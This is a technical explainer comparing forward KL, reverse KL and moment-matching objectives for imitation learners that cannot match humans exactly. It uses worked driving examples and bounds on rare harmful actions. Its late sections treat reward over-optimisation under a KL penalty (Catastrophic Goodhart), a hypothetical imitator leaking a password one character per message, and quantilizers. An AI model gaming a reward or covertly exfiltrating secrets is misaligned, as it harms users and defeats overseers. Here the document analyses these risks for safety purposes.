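# Forward KL, reverse KL or moment matching when an imitator cannot match the human exactly

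## The imitation problem and the three kinds of objective

In imitation learning, a machine learning system (the imitator) learns to act by copying the behavior of a demonstrator, which is often a person but can be another model. Language models start out by imitating human text, and engineers have used the same approach for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs. In many of these cases the imitator cannot reproduce the demonstrator exactly. The kind of error that remains then depends on the training objective, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize.

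*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers sometimes to the left of an obstacle and sometimes to the right. The imitator can output only a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) of fixed width over steering angles. The most common training method picks the curve that makes the recorded angles most probable, which is the one centered on their average. If the driver swerves left and right equally often, that average is straight ahead, so the imitator drives into the obstacle.

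Another objective would center the curve on one of the two swerves. The car would then always pass on the same side, which is safe on this road but leaves out half of what the driver does. A third kind of objective compares only chosen averages. The curve that points straight ahead matches the driver perfectly if the mean steering angle is the only average compared, but it does badly if the share of trips that end in a collision is also included.

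### Policies, trajectories and unrealizable demonstrators

A policy assigns a probability to each action *a* in each state *s* of a system. The demonstrator's probabilities are p(a|s) and the imitator's are q(a|s). Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The horizon H is the number of steps in the trajectory. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and H is the number of tokens in the response.

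The policy class is the set of policies that the imitator can represent by adjusting its parameters. Much of the theory assumes realizability. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines this as the condition that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Otherwise, the demonstrator is unrealizable, and the literature also calls the setting misspecified. The racing driver is unrealizable because a single bell curve cannot match the two humps in the driver's action distribution.

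Human demonstrators are often unrealizable. The model may be too small to match them. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of a model of limited capacity that has to represent all the text on the internet. The imitator may also lack information that the human has. A human driver can read a traffic officer's hand gestures where a car's perception system may not, and a person can act on a memory of earlier events when the imitator sees only the present moment. Physical differences can also prevent an exact match. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that a humanoid robot cannot reproduce human motion exactly, and that a robot arm without a sense of touch may bring a peg close to a hole and still fail to insert it as a person would.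 Even demonstrations that a person records by steering a robot of the same make can be impossible to reproduce, because wear and manufacturing differences change how each machine moves.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues separate three sources of error: imperfect optimization, too few demonstrations, and misspecification. More computation and more data reduce the first two, so the error that matters here is misspecification. The policy class determines how small this error can be by any given measure, but the objective determines which imperfect policy the imitator learns.

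The choice of objective matters much less when the demonstrator is realizable, because an exact copy minimizes all of these objectives. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, observe that very different imitation methods all recover the demonstrator exactly at their optimum. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested this with language models. They trained a base model further to produce the demonstrator, then had the original base model imitate it, which guaranteed that an exact copy was possible. On arithmetic puzzles and school mathematics, plain training on recorded answers matched the demonstrator, and a reverse-KL method improved neither accuracy nor speed. Objectives can still differ in the realizable case when demonstrations are scarce, as Ghasemipour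 and colleagues note for simulated robot control, but that difference should fade with more data.

### Measures of the difference

The formulas below compare p and q in a single state. Σ is a sum over actions, and E is an average over actions drawn from the policy in its subscript.

- Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)]
- Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)]
- Total variation: TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|
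- Squared Hellinger distance: H²(p, q) = Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²
- Moment matching: the largest value of |E<sub>p</sub>[f(a)] − E<sub>q</sub>[f(a)]| over all functions f in a chosen set F

Both directions of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence contain the same ratio, but forward KL weights each action by how often the demonstrator takes it, while reverse KL uses how often the imitator does. Forward KL becomes infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does. Actions the demonstrator never takes do not appear in the sum, so they increase the divergence only by taking probability away from actions the demonstrator does take. This leads to mass-covering behavior, in which the imitator spreads its probability over everything the demonstrator does and some things the demonstrator does not do.

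Reverse KL weights each action by how often the imitator takes it, so the penalty is infinite if the imitator takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. Actions that the imitator never takes add nothing to the sum, so the imitator tends to concentrate on part of the demonstrator's behavior. This is called mode-seeking, where a "mode" is a peak in a distribution. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate the tendencies of forward and reverse KL by fitting a single bell curve of adjustable width to a target with two well-separated peaks. Forward KL gives a curve with the target's mean and variance, which covers both peaks and the gap between them. Reverse KL gives a curve near one peak, and the mirror-image curve near the other peak is equally good.

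Total variation and Hellinger distance are symmetric in p and q, and both are bounded, so no single action can make them infinite. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same event. The squared Hellinger distance runs from 0 to 2 in this convention (some authors halve it). Hellinger distance is used mostly in theoretical work. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that if each trajectory receives a score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance between their trajectory distributions.

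How strict moment matching is depends on F, a set of test functions whose averages are called moments. If F contains one function, the imitator has to match one average. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest gap between the averages is exactly the total variation distance. A KL divergence of zero in either direction means that the copy is exact, whereas a zero gap in moment matching means only that the two policies have the same averages for the functions in F. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defends the method on the ground that imitation usually serves some goal the learner cannot see. If F includes that goal, an imitator that matches the demonstrator on F must perform equally well by it.

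### Whose states count

Over a whole trajectory the two KL directions differ in a second way, which follows from a short calculation. Let P be the distribution of trajectories when the demonstrator acts, and Q the distribution when the imitator acts. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next state. The first-state and environment terms are the same in P and Q, so they cancel in the ratio:

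log [P(trajectory)/Q(trajectory)] = the sum over steps t of log [p(a<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t</sub>)/q(a<sub>t</sub>|s<sub>t</sub>)]

Averaging this over the demonstrator's trajectories gives forward KL. Averaging the negative of it over the imitator's trajectories gives reverse KL:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over t of E<sub>s<sub>t</sub>∼P</sub> [KL(p(·|s<sub>t</sub>)‖q(·|s<sub>t</sub>))]

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over t of E<sub>s<sub>t</sub>∼Q</sub> [KL(q(·|s<sub>t</sub>)‖p(·|s<sub>t</sub>))]

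By the chain rule for KL divergence, forward KL adds up the imitator's errors in the states the demonstrator visits, and reverse KL adds them up in the states the imitator visits. If no recorded driver drove onto the shoulder of the road, forward KL doesn't constrain what the imitator does there. Reverse KL penalizes errors on the shoulder if the imitator drives onto it, and also penalizes the steering that led there. But reverse KL doesn't penalize an imitator that always passes on the left for being unable to drive on the right.

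In practice, the source of the states and the direction of the KL are separate choices. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) make this point about language models in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, where an imitator can minimize forward KL on text it wrote itself, or reverse KL on text the demonstrator wrote. The terms add up to a KL divergence between whole trajectories only when forward KL is used on the demonstrator's text or reverse KL on the imitator's. Even then, the usual training procedure for reverse KL is an approximation, because it treats the imitator's sampled text as fixed when it computes each update and so ignores how changing one token affects the text that follows.

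### Compounding error

The difference between the two sets of states matters because mistakes can compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classic analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε per step in the states that the demonstrator visits. After its first error, it may reach a state that no recording covers and keep making errors until the episode ends. In an episode of H steps, the first error can happen at any step and spoil up to H steps, so the expected extra cost can grow as H²ε if each step costs at most 1. With a horizon of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is 10, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.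 The imitator acts, the demonstrator labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the imitator trains again on all the labels so far. The extra cost then grows as uHε, where ε is now the error rate in the imitator's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator acts from then on. Foster and colleagues later showed that learning from recordings can avoid quadratic growth. If the demonstrator is realizable, the policy class is not too complex and the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed when training with the logarithmic loss does not depend on the horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues found that dependence on the horizon returns when the demonstrator is unrealizable.

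### What each objective requires

Forward KL is the easiest to train on because it needs only recorded states and actions. Its formula is the average of log p(a|s) plus the average of −log q(a|s), both over the demonstrator's actions, and the imitator can affect only the second term. Training raises the probability the imitator gives to each recorded action. This is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. Next-token prediction is the special case for text, and supervised fine-tuning (further training of a language model on example responses) has the same objective.

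Computing reverse KL requires the average of log p(a|s) over actions that the imitator chose, but recordings show only what the demonstrator did, not how likely it was to do something else. This problem disappears when the demonstrator is a language model, because the model can compute the probability of any text. In on-policy distillation, a smaller "student" model writes a response, a larger "teacher" model supplies its probabilities along that response, and training lowers the reverse KL between them. A person cannot supply such probabilities, so the ratio q/p has to be estimated, usually with a discriminator, which is a classifier that learns to tell the imitator's behavior from the demonstrator's. An accurate estimate can require a very large number of samples, which seems a serious practical handicap for using reverse KL to imitate people.

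Moment matching estimates both averages directly from samples, so it doesn't need the ratio. It needs test functions, and its other requirements depend on their type. Swamy and colleagues distinguish functions that score single steps from functions that score the long-run consequences of an action. Comparing single-step scores requires rollouts, which are trial runs where the imitator acts in the environment. Long-run scores can be compared in the demonstrator's states using recordings alone, but comparing them in the imitator's states also requires a demonstrator who will say what to do there.

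GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) use a discriminator to compare how often the human and the imitator visit each state-action pair. GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from p and from q to their equal mixture, and usually adds a bonus for randomness. AIRL minimizes reverse KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues built a forward-KL counterpart, FAIRL. Unlike behavior cloning, FAIRL needs rollouts, because the imitator's visit frequencies are unknown until it acts. Matching visit frequencies is also a weaker requirement than matching whole trajectories, and Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between visit frequencies is never larger than the divergence between trajectories.

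| Method | What training minimizes | Whose states | Required information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (logarithmic loss) | Forward KL between actions | Demonstrator's | Recorded states and actions |
| DAgger (logarithmic loss) | Forward KL between actions | Mostly the imitator's, pooled over rounds | Rollouts; a demonstrator who labels new states |
| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between visit frequencies | Both | Recordings, rollouts, a discriminator |
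| AIRL | Reverse KL between visit frequencies | Imitator's | Recordings, rollouts, a discriminator |
| FAIRL | Forward KL between visit frequencies | Demonstrator's | Recordings, rollouts, a discriminator |
| On-policy distillation (usual form) | Reverse KL between next tokens | Imitator's | Text from the imitator; the teacher's probabilities |
| Moment matching, single-step scores | Largest gap in averages | Both | Recordings, test functions, rollouts |
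| Moment matching, long-run scores, from recordings | Largest gap in averages | Demonstrator's | Recordings, test functions |
| Moment matching, long-run scores, with queries | Largest gap in averages | Imitator's | Test functions, rollouts, a demonstrator who answers queries |

The categories overlap. Swamy and colleagues relate GAIL to moment matching with single-step scores, because its discriminator serves as the test function. DAgger is one of the crossed pairings, with forward KL in the imitator's states. It minimizes neither KL divergence between trajectories, but Ke and colleagues show that its loss bounds the total variation between them. They also warn that, because the loss is averaged over the imitator's own states, an imitator could leave the track at once, copy the driver's corrections perfectly from then on, and still have a low average loss. They argue that reverse KL would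 penalize the departure far more heavily.

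## Exact calculations on small examples

The two invented examples below are small enough that every objective can be computed exactly. The probabilities are known and all of the imitator's options can be compared, so the only remaining error comes from misspecification.

### A driver who usually goes left

Suppose a human driver passes an obstacle on the left in 60% of trips, passes it on the right in 39%, and hits it in 1%. The imitator can choose among three policies. L nearly always goes left, and R nearly always goes right. M goes left and right equally often but hits the obstacle in 30% of trips. This case resembles a three-action example from Ke and colleagues, except that their demonstrator never takes the third action. KL divergences below are in nats, which use natural logarithms.

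| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, crash | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 |
| Forward KL | 1.13 | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

M has the lowest forward KL, so behavior cloning with unlimited data would produce an imitator that crashes 30 times as often as the human. L has a high forward KL because it almost never goes right, which contributes 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01) = 1.43 nats. The crash term for M is 0.01 × log(0.01/0.30) = −0.03 nats, so M's crashes raise its forward KL only by taking probability away from left and right.

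Under reverse KL, the crash term for M is 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01) = 1.02 nats, while the missing right turns contribute only −0.04 to L, so L scores best. L crashes exactly as often as the human, but its share of right turns is 1% instead of 39%. Reverse KL does not always rank the safer policy higher, however. M scores better than R (0.79 against 0.86), so an imitator limited to those two would choose M, which crashes 30% of the time, even though R crashes no more than the human does.

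All three symmetric measures favor M, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence that GAIL minimizes. Bounded measures keep penalties finite, but minimizing them still leads to crashes in this example.

These results depend on how often M crashes. Suppose M crashes with probability c and otherwise goes left or right with equal probability. Forward KL ranks M above L when c is below about 0.69, total variation when c is below 0.39, and reverse KL when c is below about 0.20. Even reverse KL would therefore rank M above L when M crashes in 19% of trips, because M splits more evenly between left and right. If the human never crashed, reverse KL could not rank the three policies, because each crashes at least 1% of the time and reverse KL would be infinite for all of them.

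### Moment matching with the same driver

The first test function is a direction score of −1 for a left pass, +1 for a right pass and 0 for a crash. The second is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The human's average direction score is 0.39 − 0.60 = −0.21. The averages for L, R and M are −0.97, 0.97 and 0, so their gaps from the human are 0.76, 1.18 and 0.21. The gaps in crash rate are 0, 0 and 0.29.

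If both functions have equal weight, the largest gap is 0.76 for L, 1.18 for R and 0.29 for M, so M is the best match. L becomes the best match when the crash function's weight passes about 2.6, and at a weight of 3, M's largest gap is 0.87. With the crash function alone, L and R both have a gap of zero, so always going left and always going right tie under moment matching.

Multiplying a test function by 3 doesn't change which policies match it exactly, so scaling wouldn't matter if the imitator could match the human exactly. When it can't, the choice and scaling of the test functions determine which errors remain. An engineer can use this to keep the imitator's crash rate close to the human's, but has to know beforehand that crashes matter and roughly how many missing right turns are as bad as one crash.

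### Two peaks and one bell curve

In the second example, the human's steering is a continuous number. Half the time it comes from a normal distribution centered at −3 and half the time from one centered at +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The imitator can output only a single normal distribution, with any mean and variance.

The forward-KL fit has the same mean (0) and variance (9.25) as the human's distribution. The distance of the peaks from zero contributes 9 to the variance, and the width of each peak contributes 0.25. The reverse-KL fit covers one of the peaks.

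| Imitator's curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Probability within 1 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 9.25 | 1.11 | 5.76 | 26% |
| Mean 3, variance 0.25 | 35.3 | 0.69 | 0.003% |

The human steers within 1 of zero about 0.003% of the time, and the forward-KL fit does so roughly 8,000 times as often. The one-peak curve gives the right frequency there but omits half of the human's behavior. Its reverse KL is almost exactly log 2. Wherever the curve has appreciable probability, its density is twice the human's, so log(q/p) is log 2.

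The same calculation works for unequal peaks. If a behavior makes up a share π of what the human does and doesn't overlap with the rest, an imitator that copies this behavior perfectly and does nothing else has a reverse KL of −log π. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves this and gives a more general formula that covers imperfect copies. The total reverse KL is then the reverse KL from the copy to that one behavior, minus log π.

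An imitator limited to one behavior therefore tends to keep the most common one, but not always. With a 60–40 split, −log π is 0.51 for the majority behavior and 0.92 for the minority. If the imitator can copy the minority behavior exactly but its best copy of the majority behavior is off by more than 0.41 nats, copying the minority behavior gives the lower reverse KL. The best fit under reverse KL can also change abruptly. If both sides are equally easy to copy and the human goes left 49% of the time instead of 51%, the imitator with the lowest reverse KL switches from always going left to always going right, while the forward-KL curve barely moves.

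### Why forward KL and moment matching can share a failure

The forward-KL curve matched the human's mean and variance because the normal distributions form an exponential family. This is a set of distributions of the form

q<sub>λ</sub>(x) = a(x) exp(λ·φ(x) − A(λ)),

where a(x) is a fixed base distribution (or a constant), φ(x) is a list of functions called sufficient statistics, λ is a list of adjustable parameters, and A(λ) makes the total probability 1. For normal distributions the sufficient statistics are x and x². In any such family, minimizing forward KL is the same as matching the averages of the sufficient statistics.

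Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Let q₁ be a member of the family with the same average of φ as the human distribution p, and let q₂ be any other member. The terms in log p cancel when one forward KL is subtracted from the other:

KL(p‖q₂) − KL(p‖q₁) = E<sub>p</sub>[log(q₁/q₂)] = (λ₁ − λ₂)·E<sub>p</sub>[φ] + A(λ₂) − A(λ₁)

The last expression depends on p only through the average of φ. Since q₁ has the same average, we can replace p with q₁ without changing the value, so the difference equals E<sub>q₁</sub>[log(q₁/q₂)], which is KL(q₁‖q₂). A KL divergence is positive unless the two distributions are identical, so q₁ has a lower forward KL than every other member. The proof requires a matching member with finite forward KL.

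In the two-peak example, a moment matcher that tests only x and x² would choose the same curve as forward KL. The gap would be zero, even though a quarter of the curve's probability lies where the human almost never steers. The same curve would have a gap of 0.26 under a test function that counts steering within 1 of zero.

In the driving example, the imitator's policy depends heavily on which statistics are matched. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) illustrates the equivalence of moment matching and forward KL with an exponential family on the values −1, 0 and 1 whose only statistic is the value itself. With a uniform base distribution, the member of this family that matches the driver's average of −0.21 goes left with probability 0.44, goes right with probability 0.23, and crashes with probability 0.32. Forward KL selects the same policy. If the crash indicator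 is added as a second statistic, the family includes every distribution that gives all three outcomes some probability, and both methods recover the human's 1% crash rate exactly.

Something similar happens when a policy must make two choices independently. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, works through a case with two binary variables that always agree. In driving terms, suppose the human signals and turns left in a quarter of trips and signals and turns right in the rest, but the imitator must choose the signal and the turn independently. Minimizing forward KL gives each choice its correct overall frequency, so the imitator's signal and turn disagree in 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/8 of trips, while the human's never do. Reverse KL is infinite if the signal and turn ever disagree, so minimizing it produces an imitator that always signals and turns right. Minka concludes that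 "none of the approximations is inherently superior", because the best choice depends on which properties of the human distribution one wants to keep.

*Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* (Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz, 2025) proves that much the same happens when the two behaviors are only approximately separate. Suppose the behaviors are equally common, the imitator could copy either one exactly, and each falls outside its own region at most 0.1% of the time. The paper's bound then implies that the best reverse-KL fit puts at most 1.3% of its probability in one of the two regions. Because the bound applies to the optimum, a better training algorithm wouldn't help.

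The equivalence with moment matching also determines how random the forward-KL fit is. If the base distribution is constant, log q is a constant plus a weighted sum of the sufficient statistics, so it has the same average under the human and the imitator. It follows that

entropy of q = entropy of p + KL(p‖q),

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. In the two-peak example the numbers are 2.53 = 1.42 + 1.11. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, prove the same identity for language models, averaged over contexts, at any point where training on forward KL has converged. It holds because a language model's last layer is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities and has the form of an exponential family. Whatever forward KL such a model cannot remove shows up as extra randomness of exactly the same size.

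### Limits of the labels "mass-covering" and "mode-seeking"

The choice of objective can stop mattering when the policy class is slightly richer. If the imitator in the driving example could flip a weighted coin before each trip, using L with probability 0.61 and R with probability 0.39, it would go left, go right and crash at the same rates as the human, and all of the objectives would select this mixture.

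Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue on similar grounds that the labels do not apply to distilling language models. The usual picture is of a student with a single peak, but a softmax can represent any number of peaks. They differentiate each loss with respect to the student's score for token j, which gives q<sub>j</sub> − p<sub>j</sub> for forward KL and q<sub>j</sub>(log(q<sub>j</sub>/p<sub>j</sub>) − KL(q‖p)) for reverse KL. For either loss, the derivatives are all zero only if q = p. In their toy examples, both directions reached the teacher's distribution within 200 passes of training. Early on, forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens better and reverse KL fitted the unlikely ones better.

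This argument assumes the scores in each context can vary freely. A real model computes them from weights that all contexts share, so it may not be able to get every context right at once. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the shared optimum requires exact optimization and a student with enough capacity, which are rare in practice. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, note that the gradients of the forward-KL and reverse-KL imitation objectives are the same only when the imitator matches the expert perfectly.

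Zucchet and Linderman compare forward and reverse KL in a toy model where each context is a fixed random vector and one shared weight matrix converts it into probabilities for 64 tokens. With few contexts, the student can nearly match the teacher, and the direction of the KL makes almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL makes the student more random than the teacher and reverse KL makes it less random, as expected from their labels. But with very many contexts, or a teacher that spreads its probability over many tokens, the reverse-KL student also becomes more random than the teacher. This is because reverse KL equals −E<sub>q</sub>[log p] minus the entropy of q, where p is the teacher and q is the student. If p is nearly flat, the first term hardly depends on the student, so minimizing reverse KL mainly raises the student's entropy. Zucchet and Linderman did not see this effect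 on average in actual language models, though they expect it in some contexts.

The labels also depend on the target being fixed. In KL-regularized reinforcement learning, a model maximizes a reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model, and the penalty helps determine which distribution is optimal. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that when the penalty is weak, the optimal distribution tends to be concentrated whichever direction of KL the penalty uses.

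Reverse KL can also settle between peaks that overlap. If the target is symmetric, the mirror image of any best fit is equally good, so a unique best fit must be its own mirror image and sit in the middle. *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026) constructs targets on a sphere for which the best reverse-KL fit is unique only up to a certain threshold. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, found a threshold of this kind by fitting one normal distribution to an equal mixture of two. They started each fit on one of the peaks to encourage mode-seeking, but it still moved to the midpoint unless the peaks were more than about 5 standard deviations apart. The peaks at −3 and +3 are 12 standard deviations apart. They would be at about this threshold if each had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead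 of 0.5.

Even with well-separated peaks, training may not find the best reverse-KL fit. In the two-peak example, a curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of about 2.5 is a local minimum, with a reverse KL of 5.14 compared with 0.69 for a curve at either peak. If training starts from the forward-KL curve and follows the gradient of reverse KL in small steps, the curve narrows to this local minimum and stops, and its probability within 1 of zero rises from 26% to 31%. By contrast, *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the forward-KL fit as typically a local maximum or saddle point of reverse KL, from which training would move toward a peak.

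## What a small error guarantees about actions humans rarely take

The examples above give the human's exact probabilities, so the imitator's crash rate is easy to calculate. In practice, an engineer knows at most that the imitator's overall error is small. Suppose the human takes a harmful action with probability d, and the imitator's divergence from the human is at most e. The highest probability with which the imitator could take that action depends on which divergence e bounds.

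### Bounds for a single event

Let E be the harmful event, with probability d under the human and x under the imitator. Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so we can collapse everything that might happen into two outcomes, "E happens" and "E does not happen":

KL(p‖q) ≥ d log(d/x) + (1 − d) log[(1 − d)/(1 − x)]

KL(q‖p) ≥ x log(x/d) + (1 − x) log[(1 − x)/(1 − d)]

Both lines become equalities if the imitator copies the human's relative frequencies within E and outside it, so the limits below are the best possible without further information.

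Suppose the human never does E, so d = 0. The first line then reduces to −log(1 − x), so a forward KL of at most e allows any x up to 1 − exp(−e). With e = 0.1, the imitator may do E in up to 9.5% of cases. This limit is almost the same if the human does E once in a million times.

For reverse KL, the right-hand side of the second line equals x log(1/d) plus (1 − x) log[1/(1 − d)] minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is at most log 2. It follows that

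x ≤ (e + log 2)/log(1/d),

and x must be zero if d is zero. With e = 0.1 and d = one in a million, this formula gives 5.7%. Solving the second line exactly gives 1.2%, which is still about 12,000 times the human rate.

Moment matching gives x ≤ d + e if the test functions include the one that equals 1 when E happens and 0 otherwise. If they don't, a small gap on the other functions need not limit x at all. A likelihood-ratio bound requires q ≤ t·p for every action, where t is a constant of at least 1. Summing over the actions in E gives x ≤ t·d.

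The table shows these limits for an error of 0.1 and for t = 1.1. The last column covers the opposite mistake. It gives the smallest share of the imitator's actions that a harmless behavior could make up if it makes up 10% of the human's.

| Guarantee | Highest x if the human never does E | Highest x if the human does E once in a million | Lowest share for a 10% behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL at most 0.1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
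| Reverse KL at most 0.1 | 0 | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| Moment gap at most 0.1, event tested | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Moment gap at most 0.1, event not tested | No limit | No limit | 0 |
| q ≤ 1.1p for every action | 0 | 1.1 in a million | 1% |

Reverse KL does much better than forward KL when the human never does E, but its advantage shrinks quickly once the human does E at all, because the limit on the imitator's probability of E depends only logarithmically on the human's. If the human did E one time in a billion instead of one in a million, the limit under reverse KL would fall only from 1.2% to 0.7%. To guarantee that the imitator does a one-in-a-million action at most ten times in a million, the forward KL would have to be below 6.7 millionths of a nat, or the reverse KL below 14 millionths. Under either measure, the total error has to be about as small as the probability of the rare event. Moment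 matching could give the same guarantee with a gap of 0.1, but only if the engineer multiplied the test function for E by about 11,000.

It is also hard to tell from data whether a human never takes an action or takes it one time in a million, because a few thousand recordings will almost certainly contain no example of an action that rare. Since recordings don't provide the reverse KL either, *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), which aims to learn an expert's unstated safety constraints, uses forward KL, which gives a weaker limit on actions the expert never takes.

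### Dropped behavior

If an imitator omits a behavior that makes up a share m of human actions, and copies the rest in the right proportions, each remaining action has 1/(1 − m) times its human probability. As in the two-peak example, the reverse KL is the log of that ratio, or 0.105 nats when m is 10%, while the forward KL is infinite. A reverse KL of 0.1 nats therefore allows the imitator to omit up to 9.5% of what humans do. This reverses the result for harmful events, where a forward KL of 0.1 nats allows the imitator to do things humans never do up to 9.5% of the time.

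A small forward KL protects common behaviors well but gives little protection to rare ones. The penalty is infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to something the human does, but the imitator can avoid this by keeping a tiny probability for it. If a behavior makes up 1% of what the human does, a forward KL of 0.1 allows the imitator to reduce its probability to about one in six million.

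A bound of q ≤ t·p limits only how far the imitator can exceed the human's probabilities, so the imitator can still drop actions that together make up as much as 1 − 1/t of the human's behavior. Preventing omissions requires the opposite bound, p ≤ t·q, which would keep a 10% behavior at 9.1% or more when t = 1.1. If q ≤ t·p everywhere, reverse KL is at most log t, and if p ≤ t·q everywhere, forward KL is at most log t. The converse fails, since the table shows that an imitator with a reverse KL of 0.1 can make one rare event 12,000 times as likely as the human does.

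### Probability and expected harm

A cap on the probability of an event also does not, by itself, cap the average harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning with a reverse-KL penalty toward a base model. It proves that if a quantity has a heavy tail under the base model (its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate), another policy can make the quantity's average arbitrarily high while keeping the KL arbitrarily close to zero. To raise the average by about c, the policy raises the chance of exceeding a large threshold s to c/s. The KL shrinks to zero as s grows.

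Their theorem is about rewards but applies equally to losses. Suppose a human trader's losses exceed s dollars with probability 1/s² (for s of at least 1), so the average loss is $2. An imitator that loses more than a million dollars once in every 10,000 trades has an average loss of over $100, yet its reverse KL from the trader can be as low as 0.002 nats. A likelihood-ratio bound with t = 1.1 would keep the average loss to at most $2.20, because it lets the imitator make any given loss at most t times as likely as the human does. If the human's loss distribution has a light tail, bounding the reverse KL also bounds the imitator's average loss, which approaches the human's as the KL goes to zero.

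Reverse KL can strictly limit outcomes that are improbable enough. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that a reward model would score highly, and the best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat. Producing that string in 1% of responses would require a reverse KL of 13.35 nats. But a category of conduct, such as insulting the user, covers an enormous number of strings, and the bound depends on their total probability.

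### Whole trajectories

The same inequalities hold if p and q are distributions over entire trajectories. E can then be a pattern that no single step reveals, such as leaking a password one character per message, and e is the total error over all steps. Training reports usually give the average loss per token, which can be small even when the total is large.

An average error of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 1,000-token response. If this error is measured in forward KL, the imitator could do something the human never does in 63% of its responses. If it is measured in reverse KL, an action that the human takes in one response in a million could appear in about 9.5% of the imitator's responses. With a total reverse KL of 13.8 nats, the natural log of one million, the imitator could take that action in every response.

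Likelihood ratios multiply across steps, so a bound of 1.001 at each of 1,000 steps limits the ratio for the whole trajectory to about 2.7. A bound of 1.1 at each of 100 steps allows a ratio of nearly 14,000. For a one-in-a-million event, that is no better than a reverse KL of 0.1 for the whole trajectory. With single-step moment matching, if d is now the human's average rate of E per step and the average gap between the imitator's rate and the human's is e, then E occurs at most H(d + e) times on average over H steps.

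### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to enforce a likelihood-ratio bound in a system that also pursues a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the system, which Taylor named a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as one that weights actions by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction, in proportion to the base probabilities. If it uses the top 10%, it makes each of these actions ten times as likely as before and never takes the others. If it uses the top fraction r, then q ≤ p/r for every action, which is a likelihood-ratio bound with t = 1/r.

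The bound covers harms that nobody has listed. However much harm each action does, as long as the amount is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/r times that of sampling from the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee achieves more of the goal. The guarantee must hold even when only one action is harmful, so no action's probability can exceed 1/r times its base probability. The quantilizer is the best policy within these caps because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the caps allow until the total reaches 1.

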